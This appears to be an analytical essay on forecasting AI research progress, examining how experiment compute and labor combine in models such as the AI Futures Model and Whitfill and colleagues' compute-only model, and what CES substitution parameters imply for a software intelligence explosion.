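Fixing the split of chips between AI coders and experiments probably causes only a small error. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the best shares stay the same however productive AI coders become. The AI Futures Model treats labor and compute as slight complements, so as AI coders improve, the company should move some chips from them to experiments. If human coders are ignored, a tenfold improvement in AI coders would justify cutting their share by only about 15% at the default settings. Fixed shares are less realistic for earlier years, when AI could do so few coding tasks that AI coders had little use for more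 chips.

A company has more room to change how it splits compute between research and customers. If OpenAI had stopped serving users in 2024 and used those chips for experiments, its experiment compute would have risen by a factor of 1.4 and, at ζ = 0.65, the contribution of that compute by a factor of 1.24. In 2025, the same move would have nearly doubled experiment compute and raised its contribution by a factor of about 1.5. A company could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that helps pay for its chips.

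In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed the timeline model to simulate the leading AI model's training run, because a company has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better methods. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. The timeline model's compute projections still dated from December 2025, although Halstead had since come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure.

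### When compute is the only input

Whitfill and colleagues take the importance of compute to its limit by leaving labor out. Their argument has three steps. First, a model's time horizon, Y, depends only on its effective compute:

Y = F(S · C_train)

C_train is the compute used in the final training run, and F can be any smooth function. Second, experiment compute, C, is the only research input in the law of motion:

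dS/dt ∝ C^λ · S^(1−β)

Under balanced growth, software efficiency then grows r times as fast as experiment compute, where r = λ/β. Third, experiments and training each keep a constant share of R&D compute, so both grow at the same rate, g. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent, then:

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + r) · g

If γ and r are constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. A company that halves the growth rate of its compute also halves the growth rate of its horizons.

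Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take r ≈ 0.95 from Ho and Whitfill's earlier work. With OpenAI's compute growing 3.7x a year, these values imply that the horizon doubles every 7.2 months, almost exactly what METR observed from 2019 to 2025. The three numbers come from largely separate data, so the match supports the model, though its closeness is partly luck. When Whitfill and colleagues infer software progress from horizons, they get 3.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2x to 37x.

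### What the proof assumes

The proof that γ is constant relies on steady past growth in both horizons and compute. If γ had been changing, steady compute growth would not have produced steady horizon growth. A constant γ means that F is a power law, and the forecast assumes that the same power law will hold for much more capable models.

The model also leaves out delays. In it, software growth has already settled at its balanced rate, and a company benefits from new compute as soon as it has it. In reality, training and releasing an AI model takes months.

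The assumption of constant shares is more fragile than Whitfill and colleagues suggest. They show that if training and experiment compute grow at different rates, the error in the term that γ multiplies is:

(s_exp − r · s_train) · (growth rate of C_train − growth rate of C)

Here s_exp and s_train are the shares of R&D compute that go to experiments and training. The error disappears if both kinds of compute grow equally fast or if the first bracket is zero, and the paper describes both conditions as plausible. But with r near 1, the first bracket is zero only if a company splits its R&D compute about evenly. At OpenAI's 2024 split of roughly 90 to 10, the bracket is about 0.8, so the error is about 80% of the difference in growth rates.

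The growth rates can differ a lot. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending almost doubled. These differences may average out over several years, but they make the formula a poor guide to any single model.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models should lie on straight lines with slope γ when compute and horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, including some Llama horizons they measured directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

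A single slope fitted the data well, with an R² of 0.906. The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest to make full use of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's training compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same loss. This raised R² to 0.949.

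At the estimated slope, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. If methods stayed fixed, even very fast growth in training compute would therefore lengthen horizons slowly. In this model, about half of past horizon growth came from better software.

The test supports only the first step of the argument. A model in which human researchers produced all software progress would predict the same straight lines, because each family holds software constant. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the result cannot distinguish their model from others with a constant γ. The assumption that experiment compute alone drives software progress remains untested.

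### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

There are good reasons to expect compute growth to slow. AI 2027's compute forecast projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25x a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5x a year, so that company's compute will grow 3.4x a year. A share growing 1.5x a year would go from a tenth of the world's compute to all of it in less than six years. Once the share stops growing, the company's compute can grow only as fast as the world's, and in the compute-only model horizon growth falls by a third.

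Faster growth in the world's supply could make up for this, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that annual capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and wait for returns before paying for the next step. Growth slows as each step takes longer to build.

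Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assume that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assume that the amount of computation a dollar buys will grow as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. They forecast horizon growth by multiplying future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, so they don't need separate values of γ and r for this.

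The slowdown projected from about 2028 delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability by four years, to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. Each doubling still needed in 2028 adds seven months of delay. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it needs 2.3 more doublings to reach the same length, which adds another 16 months of delay.

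Whitfill and colleagues also checked what happens if the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen lines is real. A curve that allows for it fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and lengthens the delays. With that curve, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two. This result extrapolates a slight bend in 30 data points across many orders of magnitude, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

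### Adding labor to the model

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the law of motion through a Cobb-Douglas function. If compute growth halves while hiring continues at its old pace, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slows along with compute, which is plausible because the same investors pay for both, the reduction is again close to 50%.

The appendix appears to swap the weights on labor and compute. It gives labor an exponent of 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI. But in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), 0.67 is the exponent on compute, the middle of a range from 0.59 to 0.75. Using 0.67 for labor instead would raise their return from 0.96 to 1.10.

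The two sources also use different growth rates for OpenAI's staff, 1.6x a year in the appendix and 2.3x in Ho and Whitfill. The table shows how much horizon growth falls in each case if compute growth halves from 3.7x to 1.9x a year, with r at 0.95.

| Exponent on labor | Staff grows 1.6x a year | Staff grows 2.3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67, as in the appendix | 43% | 38% |
| 0.33, as in Ho and Whitfill | 47% | 44% |

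Correcting the exponent makes labor less important and brings the result closer to the compute-only model. The correction therefore slightly strengthens their conclusion that adding staff changes little.

It applies only to human staff, though, and AI could make labor grow much faster than hiring does. With the corrected exponent, labor would have to grow almost 50-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to cancel out a halving of compute growth. Growth that fast might be possible for a year or two if AI took over most research tasks. A Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that labor can always make up for missing compute at this rate.

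### The model against 2026

Horizons have recently grown much faster than the compute-only model allows. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, about half the old one. For compute to explain this, it would have to grow more than 12-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold. OpenAI's total compute spending is only tripling in 2026, so each dollar would have to buy about four times as much computation as it did a year earlier. A delay between buying chips and releasing models would make the mismatch worse, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew only 1.8-fold in 2025.

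The mismatch looks smaller if one compares levels. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November. Going from five hours to 27 in about a year would require compute to grow roughly sixfold, still well above the growth in spending. However, METR changed its tasks in between, so the two horizons aren't strictly comparable.

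The acceleration extends beyond time horizons. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's findings at Anthropic. Since October 2025, an index combining many tests has risen by about 29 points a year, compared with 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other assumptions about how hard the tests are give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to such an index, as the AI Futures Model assumes, then effective compute is growing about twice as fast as before. The link from effective compute to horizons, F, may not have changed.

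METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the speed-up at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence. Experiment compute, the research input in Whitfill and colleagues' model, could still have grown faster. But if training compute kept growing at its old rate, experiment compute would have to grow more than 50-fold a year to double horizon growth by itself. No company has reported anything close to that, and Davidson says that labor growth has accelerated but compute growth has not. The most likely error is therefore the assumption that labor doesn't matter, especially if METR is right that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

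Horizon growth also sped up earlier, from about 3x a year before 2024 to about 10x a year afterwards, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The first reasoning models probably explain this better than AI labor does, and Epoch AI notes that tasks with answers that are hard to check may not have seen the same speed-up. Whitfill and colleagues' proof that γ is constant also assumes steady growth, but if growth changed that much, it was not steady even during the period they used.

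The forecast dates already look too late. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from a 27-hour horizon. At the current pace, AI models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in September 2027. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it in mid-2028, too early for a slowdown starting in 2028 to delay it much. The forecasting model's main prediction, that horizon growth falls in proportion to compute growth, has not been tested because compute growth has not yet slowed.

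## How far labor can replace experiment compute

The AI 2027 timelines model left experiment compute out of its research equation, and Whitfill and colleagues left out labor. A model with both inputs has to specify how much research a company gets when one input grows much faster than the other. This will matter most once AI can do the coding, because a company might then multiply its labor a thousandfold in less time than it takes to double its chips.

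### The CES function

The AI Futures Model combines the two inputs with a CES function, in which the elasticity of substitution is the same at every mix of inputs:

X = (α · C^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is experiment throughput, C is experiment compute and L is labor, all relative to today's levels. In the AI Futures Model, C is raised to the compute exponent, ζ, and L to the parallel exponent, λ, before they are used here. Serial labor means labor after λ is applied.

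The weight α describes how much compute matters at today's mix. If α is 0.5, adding 1% more compute raises throughput by about 0.5%, and so does adding 1% more labor. The parameter ρ determines how quickly extra labor loses value as labor grows faster than compute. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent.

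At σ = 0, where ρ is minus infinity, labor and compute are perfect complements, like drivers and trucks, so labor beyond what the compute can use adds nothing. For σ between 0 and 1, extra labor helps, but only up to a limit. At σ = 1, where ρ is 0, the equation becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, C^α · L^(1−α), and every doubling of labor raises throughput by the same factor. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company could still make some progress without any chips.

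When labor and compute are complements (ρ is negative), L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so X approaches a limit of α^(1/ρ). The table shows throughput with equal weights and a fixed amount of compute.

| ρ | σ | 10x serial labor | 1,000x serial labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (perfect complements) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
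| −0.155 (AI Futures Model's median) | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 88 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

With ten times the labor, the AI Futures Model's median and the Cobb-Douglas function differ by only about a tenth. With a thousand times the labor, they differ by a factor of 2.4. As labor grows without limit, the AI Futures Model's median approaches a ceiling, while the Cobb-Douglas function keeps rising. Functions that give similar results for moderate changes in labor can therefore give very different forecasts for a company with millions of AI coders.

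Today's data cover only moderate changes. If AI makes researchers 2.83 times faster, as Kwa calculated from Anthropic's code, throughput rises 1.68x under Cobb-Douglas, 1.65x at ρ = −0.155 and 1.48x at ρ = −1. METR estimates that the overall speed-up at Anthropic is between 1.3x and 3x, a range too wide to distinguish between these predictions.

In the AI Futures Model, the ceiling applies only to coding labor. The model then multiplies throughput by research taste, so better judgment can still raise research effort once extra coding no longer helps, although the model caps taste too. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanied AI 2027, made a similar distinction. It estimated that AI able to do all coding would make software progress 5 times as fast, and that AI with the judgment of the best human researchers would make it 25 times as fast.

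### Parameters from thought experiments

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, only some of the model's parameter values are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Few people have intuitions about ρ, so the modelers infer it from answers to questions about imaginary companies. For example, they ask how much research would slow down if a company had a tenth of the experiment compute, and how fast it would go with unlimited coding labor. The answer to the second question is the ceiling, α^(1/ρ), and the modelers' 90% interval for it is 2 to 201.

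With equal weights, a ceiling of 2 means ρ = −1, and a ceiling of 201 means ρ = −0.13. The interval therefore includes both a company that can barely use extra coders and one that Cobb-Douglas would approximate well until its labor had grown enormously.

These answers constrain each other. The interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is a ceiling of about 20, which requires a weight on compute of 0.63 at ρ = −0.155. With the model's default exponent on compute, cutting compute tenfold would then slow experiments by a factor of 2.7, and unlimited compute with today's coders would speed them up about 600 times. A forecaster who finds any of these figures absurd has to change at least one of the others. Two answers cannot determine three unknowns (α, ρ and ζ), so the modelers need at least one more judgment, such as how much unlimited compute would help.

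A single estimate narrows down the choice of function even less. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the AI coders in their forecast would make coding about 100 times faster and overall progress 5 times faster. This fits both a CES function with equal weights and ρ = −0.28 and a Cobb-Douglas function with a labor exponent of 0.35. With unlimited coding labor, the speed-up is at most 12x under the CES function but has no limit under the Cobb-Douglas function.

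People at AI companies should be fairly good at answering the question about having less compute, because they have worked with less, whereas nobody has comparable experience of unlimited labor. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7x a year after ChatGPT, which is tenfold in less than two years. Researchers who remember having a tenth of the compute can't isolate its effect, because the company also had fewer staff and easier discoveries ahead of it then. But they know which projects they could not run.

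*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to suppose that 30 digital copies of each employee had joined their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. Their estimates of the overall speed-up were mostly between 2x and 20x.

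| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5x |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3x |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10x |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3x |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5x to 10x |

The five researchers' answers cover almost the whole disputed range of ρ. If the 900-fold increase in labor carries no penalty for parallel work, a 2x speed-up implies a ρ of about −1, and a 20x speed-up implies about −0.07. With a penalty of λ = 0.5 on the number of copies, the most optimistic researcher's answer implies that labor and compute are slight substitutes.

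The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4's estimates imply a smaller speed-up over ten years of normal progress than over three, whereas researcher 5's imply a larger one. When the interviewers asked how much a company would gain from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible, one researcher said 5% and another said tenfold. Companies could investigate this question now, since it concerns how AI research already works.

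Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks they represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also predate the AI agents that now write most of the leading companies' code. A new round could ask researchers how their queue of experiments changed as coding took less work. Their answers about a 900-fold increase would still be guesses, but they would draw on some experience of abundant labor.

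### The case for a tight bottleneck

Skeptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and that experiments need chips. Better planning can get more out of a company's existing chips, but only until its experiments are as efficient as possible. Each new improvement also takes more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of chips, progress must eventually slow down however many AI researchers the company has.

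Epoch AI quantified this argument by analogy with other industries. It said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly ideas and experiments depend on each other in AI research, but that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often complements. It cited a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that if AI research were similar, a software-only singularity would stop before software became ten times as efficient.

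Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, is a long reply to this argument. Davidson first calculates that, under the argument's assumptions, with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the fastest possible progress is about six times today's pace. He reports that other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

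The analogy's strength is that it uses measurements, while the alternative relies mostly on intuition. It also matches the account of one of the five researchers Forethought interviewed, who said that experiments already had to wait in a backlog, so more labor would not help enormously.

### Replies to the analogy

Davidson's most basic objection is that the economic estimates cover too small a range. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Economists chose the CES function partly for mathematical convenience, and nobody has tested it over such a range. The objection applies equally to forecasts of a fast explosion that use the same function. It makes any estimated ceiling less certain but doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher.

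Most of the estimates describe how output responds within a year or so, and long-run estimates tend to show weaker bottlenecks. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because businesses need time to invent methods suited to a new mix of inputs. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has nowhere to put them, but over decades its owners can design production around cheap labor. Davidson argues that AI researchers who think very fast might make the equivalent adjustment in days or weeks, so ρ could soon be close to 0.

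This is plausible for changes that need only thought, such as reorganizing teams or rewriting software. But a company also has to learn which new ways of doing research are effective. That probably requires experiments, in which case the adjustment itself would have to wait for compute.

Manufacturing data also measure only what happens when a factory hires more workers of the same kind, whereas an AI company would get researchers who were more numerous, faster and more capable. Davidson cites a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. The AI Futures Model already accounts for most of the gain from better researchers through research taste, so a modeler who also raised ρ to reflect it would count the same gain twice.

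A more important reply is that companies need experiments rather than chips, and better software reduces the compute each experiment requires. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. The skeptics' argument assumes that one essential input stays fixed, but research labor and the number of experiments both grow as software improves.

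A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Better software does not increase the number of these experiments, because it makes the largest runs more powerful in the same proportion. Davidson replies that, if this were right, progress should have slowed over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute and the number of such experiments the world could run fell. Progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an absolute limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, because companies were adding researchers throughout the period and may have needed them to make up for having fewer large experiments.

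The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how large experiments have to be. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that some methods work only at scale. For example, training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Researchers who had tested it only on small models could have dropped a very useful method.

Davidson also suggests that a company needs only one route to better AI that avoids large experiments. It might write better software around existing models, for instance, or have its AI systems produce training data for their successors. In a CES function with complements, the scarcest input determines the result, but a company can choose the least restricted route. Halving the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to 32. This argument requires that the routes needing little compute can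 improve AI enough, and nobody knows whether they can.

Finally, Davidson finds the ceilings hard to believe. He considers it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would fall short of thirtyfold. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He treats this as one of his strongest arguments, but it is another answer to a thought experiment about conditions nobody has seen. Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic can accept the low ceiling.

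Davidson's range is also more optimistic than the answers in Forethought's interviews. At ρ = −0.2 with equal weights, 900 times the labor gives a 10x speed-up, and four of the five researchers expected that much or less. Part of the gap may arise because the interviewers asked about copies no smarter than existing employees. Even so, the interviews are a reason to give more weight to values of ρ below −0.2 than Davidson does.

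Davidson says the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until AI labor has grown by several factors of ten. With a hundred times the labor, the two values give speed-ups of 6x and 10x. With a thousand times, they give 10x and 32x, which most forecasters would consider a substantial difference.

### What the history of compute implies

The strongest objection to a low ρ comes from the online discussion of Davidson's note. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition system whose 2012 success started the deep learning boom, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude. Labor grew by three or four orders of magnitude, or perhaps two after allowing for the parallel penalty. If the two inputs were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made one of them almost worthless at some point.

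If ρ is −0.4 and labor and compute matter equally today, the CES function implies that unlimited labor in 2012 would have sped up research by only 1%, because so few chips were available. Even a few years ago, when companies had a hundredth of today's compute, unlimited labor would have sped up research by a factor of only 1.4, assuming they had today's staff. It is hard to believe that additional researchers contributed so little. At ρ = −0.155, the maximum speed-up in 2012 would have been 2x, or about 6x with the AI Futures Model's exponent on compute, which is less absurd but still low.

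If a skeptic instead assumes that labor and compute were well matched in 2012, then chips must be so abundant today that labor is the bottleneck, and adding AI researchers should speed up progress enormously. Under strong complementarity, companies should also have spent a smaller share of their research budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but they have spent a larger share.

Davidson found this argument compelling against the simple CES function, and it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2. He thought the argument was weaker if the compute input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. That number has changed little, or even fallen, while labor has perhaps grown tenfold after all penalties. If ρ is −0.4 and labor grows tenfold relative to the number of these experiments, the gain from adding 1% more labor would fall from 0.5% to about 0.3%. Researchers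 would notice compute getting scarcer, but their work would still be useful, which seems to describe AI companies quite well.

A CES function with a ceiling on the gains from labor always has one on the gains from compute as well. But perhaps more compute always helps, while extra labor helps only up to some fixed multiple, because there is a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment. This would fit the history and still prevent an explosion. It would also mean that a company expanding its staff and chips together would eventually gain nothing from the additional staff, which seems odd, though Davidson does not rule it out.

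History therefore makes a tight bottleneck on total compute unlikely, but it provides much less evidence about a bottleneck on large experiments. Estimates of σ from companies' spending have the same problem, and give opposite results depending on which kind of compute they count.

### Whether Cobb-Douglas is good enough

Kwa's model for METR avoids choosing ρ by using a Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa notes that this is the one major difference from the AI Futures Model that makes his forecast earlier. The AI Futures Model's plausible range for ρ includes zero, so Kwa asked Lifland why its modelers had not used Cobb-Douglas. Kwa recalls Lifland answering that Cobb-Douglas implausibly gives infinite progress if compute becomes infinite while labor stays constant.

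Kwa does not find it so implausible. He thinks a company with infinite compute and today's staff would need days or weeks to reach superintelligence, a speed-up of 100x to 1,000x. Its AI systems might then take months to develop algorithms that would take people billions of years with today's compute. Labor is much more likely to run far ahead of compute than the reverse, so the ceiling on how much extra labor can speed up progress matters more for forecasts.

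Kwa's other reason for using Cobb-Douglas is that in his simulations, the ratio of labor to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period he forecasts, and it stays roughly constant when AI research reaches 99% automation around 2034. Lifland replied that this does not hold in the AI Futures Model, where AI can eventually do all the coding. Human coders then no longer limit labor, which can grow as fast as AI systems improve. Lifland agreed that Cobb-Douglas was a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model, where some tasks always remain for people.

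Both are right about their own models, but the choice matters even less than Kwa's argument suggests because his labor exponent is so low. The table compares his model, which raises labor to the power 0.2, to the AI Futures Model with λ = 0.5, ρ = −0.155 and equal weights. Compute and research taste stay fixed in both.

| Increase in the number of coders | Kwa's Cobb-Douglas function | AI Futures Model's CES function |
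|---|---|---|
| 100x | 2.5x | 2.9x |
| 10,000x | 6.3x | 6.7x |
| 1 million x | 16x | 13x |
| 1 billion x | 63x | 27x |
| Unlimited | No limit | 88x |

Kwa's function and the AI Futures Project's differ by no more than about a fifth for increases of up to a million times as many coders. Kwa's has no ceiling, but it rises so slowly that this hardly matters until labor has grown further than it does in most forecasts of the Automated Coder. METR therefore describes Cobb-Douglas as similar to the AI Futures Project's treatment of labor and compute. The similarity depends on the exponents, though. With a labor exponent of 0.5, Cobb-Douglas gives a thousandfold speed-up from a million times as many coders.

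Kwa has also questioned whether a CES function makes sense at such extremes. A superhuman AI researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute, in which case the function's parameters would change along with its inputs. Forecasters who were asked about human researchers with more compute, or about unlimited labor of today's kind, would not have taken this into account.

### When progress can sustain itself

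A CES function gives the pace of research at a single moment for a given amount of labor and compute. It doesn't determine how much harder the next improvement will be or how much labor that improvement will add. To include those effects, a modeler has to put the function's output into the law of motion.

Suppose software efficiency is growing 5x a year when a company suddenly gets unlimited AI labor but no more chips. If that labor can speed up research by at most 5.7x, the ceiling from Epoch AI's manufacturing analogy, and the difficulty exponent, β, is 0.5, software becomes 31 times as efficient in the first year. In the second year it improves only 3.3x, which is slower than before the AI labor arrived. The ceiling limits the speed of research, so software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

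Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. He puts the chance of one despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. At β = 0.5, and from the same starting pace, an explosion would require research to go about 390 times as fast as today. With equal weights, the ceiling on the speed-up is that high only if ρ is above −0.12. At β = 0.3, a 63-fold speed-up would be enough, and ρ could be as low as −0.17. Most economic estimates of ρ are too low for an explosion in either case, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

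Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would keep accelerating indefinitely. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, S. They also hold experiment compute fixed and apply λ to all research effort. Under these assumptions, the condition for indefinite acceleration depends on σ.

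| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration | Condition on the returns ratio, r = λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | r above 1 |
| σ = 1 | (1 − α)λ > β | r above 1/(1 − α) |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | None; improvements must get easier to find |

When σ is above 1, labor can fully replace compute, so the usual test applies and r must be above 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), labor supplies only part of research effort, so each improvement has to yield more. With equal weights on labor and compute, r must be above 2. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, it must be above 3, which is about three times their estimate of r for OpenAI.

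When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so the growth rate of software is at most a constant divided by S^β. This upper limit falls as software improves unless β is negative. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

The rule's sharp distinction between σ = 0.99 and σ = 1.01 matters only in the very long run. For a while, growth can accelerate at any σ above zero. The growth rate of software rises as long as 1% more labor raises research effort by more than 1/r percent. With equal weights, this gain starts at 0.5% and falls as labor becomes abundant. Acceleration therefore requires r above 2 at the start and ends when S has risen by a factor of (r − 1)^(−1/ρ).

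| ρ | Rise in S before acceleration ends, r = 3 | Rise in S before acceleration ends, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2x | 4x |
| −0.4 | 5.7x | 32x |
| −0.155 | 88x | 7,700x |
| 0 | No end | No end |

The result for r = 3 and ρ = −0.4 matches Epoch AI's conclusion that an explosion would fizzle out before a tenfold gain in efficiency. Davidson was not sure how Epoch AI had reached that figure, and these values are one possible way to get it. At r = 5, the same ρ would allow a gain of more than thirtyfold, so the conclusion depends on r as well as on the analogy with manufacturing. The acceleration can also be slight, as with r = 3, λ = 1 and ρ = −0.155, where growth peaks at 1.4 times its initial rate.

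Real companies would start in a worse position than the table assumes, because full automation would probably begin with far more labor than they have today. With a hundred times the serial labor and ρ = −0.155, labor's contribution has already fallen to 0.33, so further acceleration would require r above 3.

These conditions change if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Effective compute and labor would then both grow in proportion to S, and so would research effort, whatever the value of σ. The condition for lasting acceleration would again be r above 1. If only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are useful, better software doesn't reduce the compute they need, and the stricter conditions apply. The necessary size of experiments may therefore matter more for an intelligence explosion than the exact value of σ.

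Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows another way around the rule. In this model, AI and people divide research tasks that are complements, with σ around 0.6. Progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough, because the bottleneck then loosens faster than research gets harder. Tadepalli finds that learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for learning how fast efficiency improves.

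Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out bottlenecks on experiment compute, so these percentages do not settle the argument about chips. But the same mechanism could apply to those bottlenecks if AI researchers kept finding kinds of research that needed less compute, so that compute's weight in the CES function kept falling. The AI Futures Model keeps that weight fixed. Lifland gives the possibility of such a shift as one of his two main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model predicts.

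## Estimating substitution from AI companies' spending

Most values of σ in the debate over compute bottlenecks come from data on factories and from questions about hypothetical companies. AI companies' choices between hiring people and buying compute are another source of evidence. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. Companies should therefore have used far more compute per researcher if experiments can easily replace researchers' time, but about the same amount if each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

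### From prices to σ

Suppose a company wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible. It employs L people at a wage of w and uses C units of experiment compute at a price of p. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff, because otherwise the company could save money by shifting its budget. One more unit of compute must therefore add p/w times as much research as one more employee. In a CES function with a weight of α on compute, this means:

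(α / (1 − α)) · (C/L)^(−1/σ) = p/w

Solving for C/L and taking logarithms gives:

ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + σ · ln(α / (1 − α))

The last term is constant, so σ is the slope of a line.

If compute halves in price and wages don't change, a company with σ = 1 doubles its compute per employee and splits its budget between compute and staff as before. At σ = 2, it uses four times as much compute per employee, so its compute spending doubles relative to its staff spending. At σ = 0.5, it uses 1.4 times as much, and compute's share of the budget falls. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on compute as compute gets cheaper therefore behaves as if σ were above 1.

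### Four companies over eleven years

Whitfill and Wu applied this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list for the companies add up to only 25. They assumed that AI did no research work before 2025, so L is human staff. Most of the data required some guesswork.

| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
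|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job postings, salary websites and visa records | Salary is always 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices, adjusted for the speed of the chips | Which chips each company used each year |
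| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by year | No change in years without a major release |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024 holds for every company and year |

They also gave each company its own constant term, so that permanent differences between companies would not affect the slope.

The resulting σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. This would make labor and compute strong substitutes. Compute had become cheaper, yet companies were spending a larger share of their research budgets on it.

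### Counting experiments instead of compute

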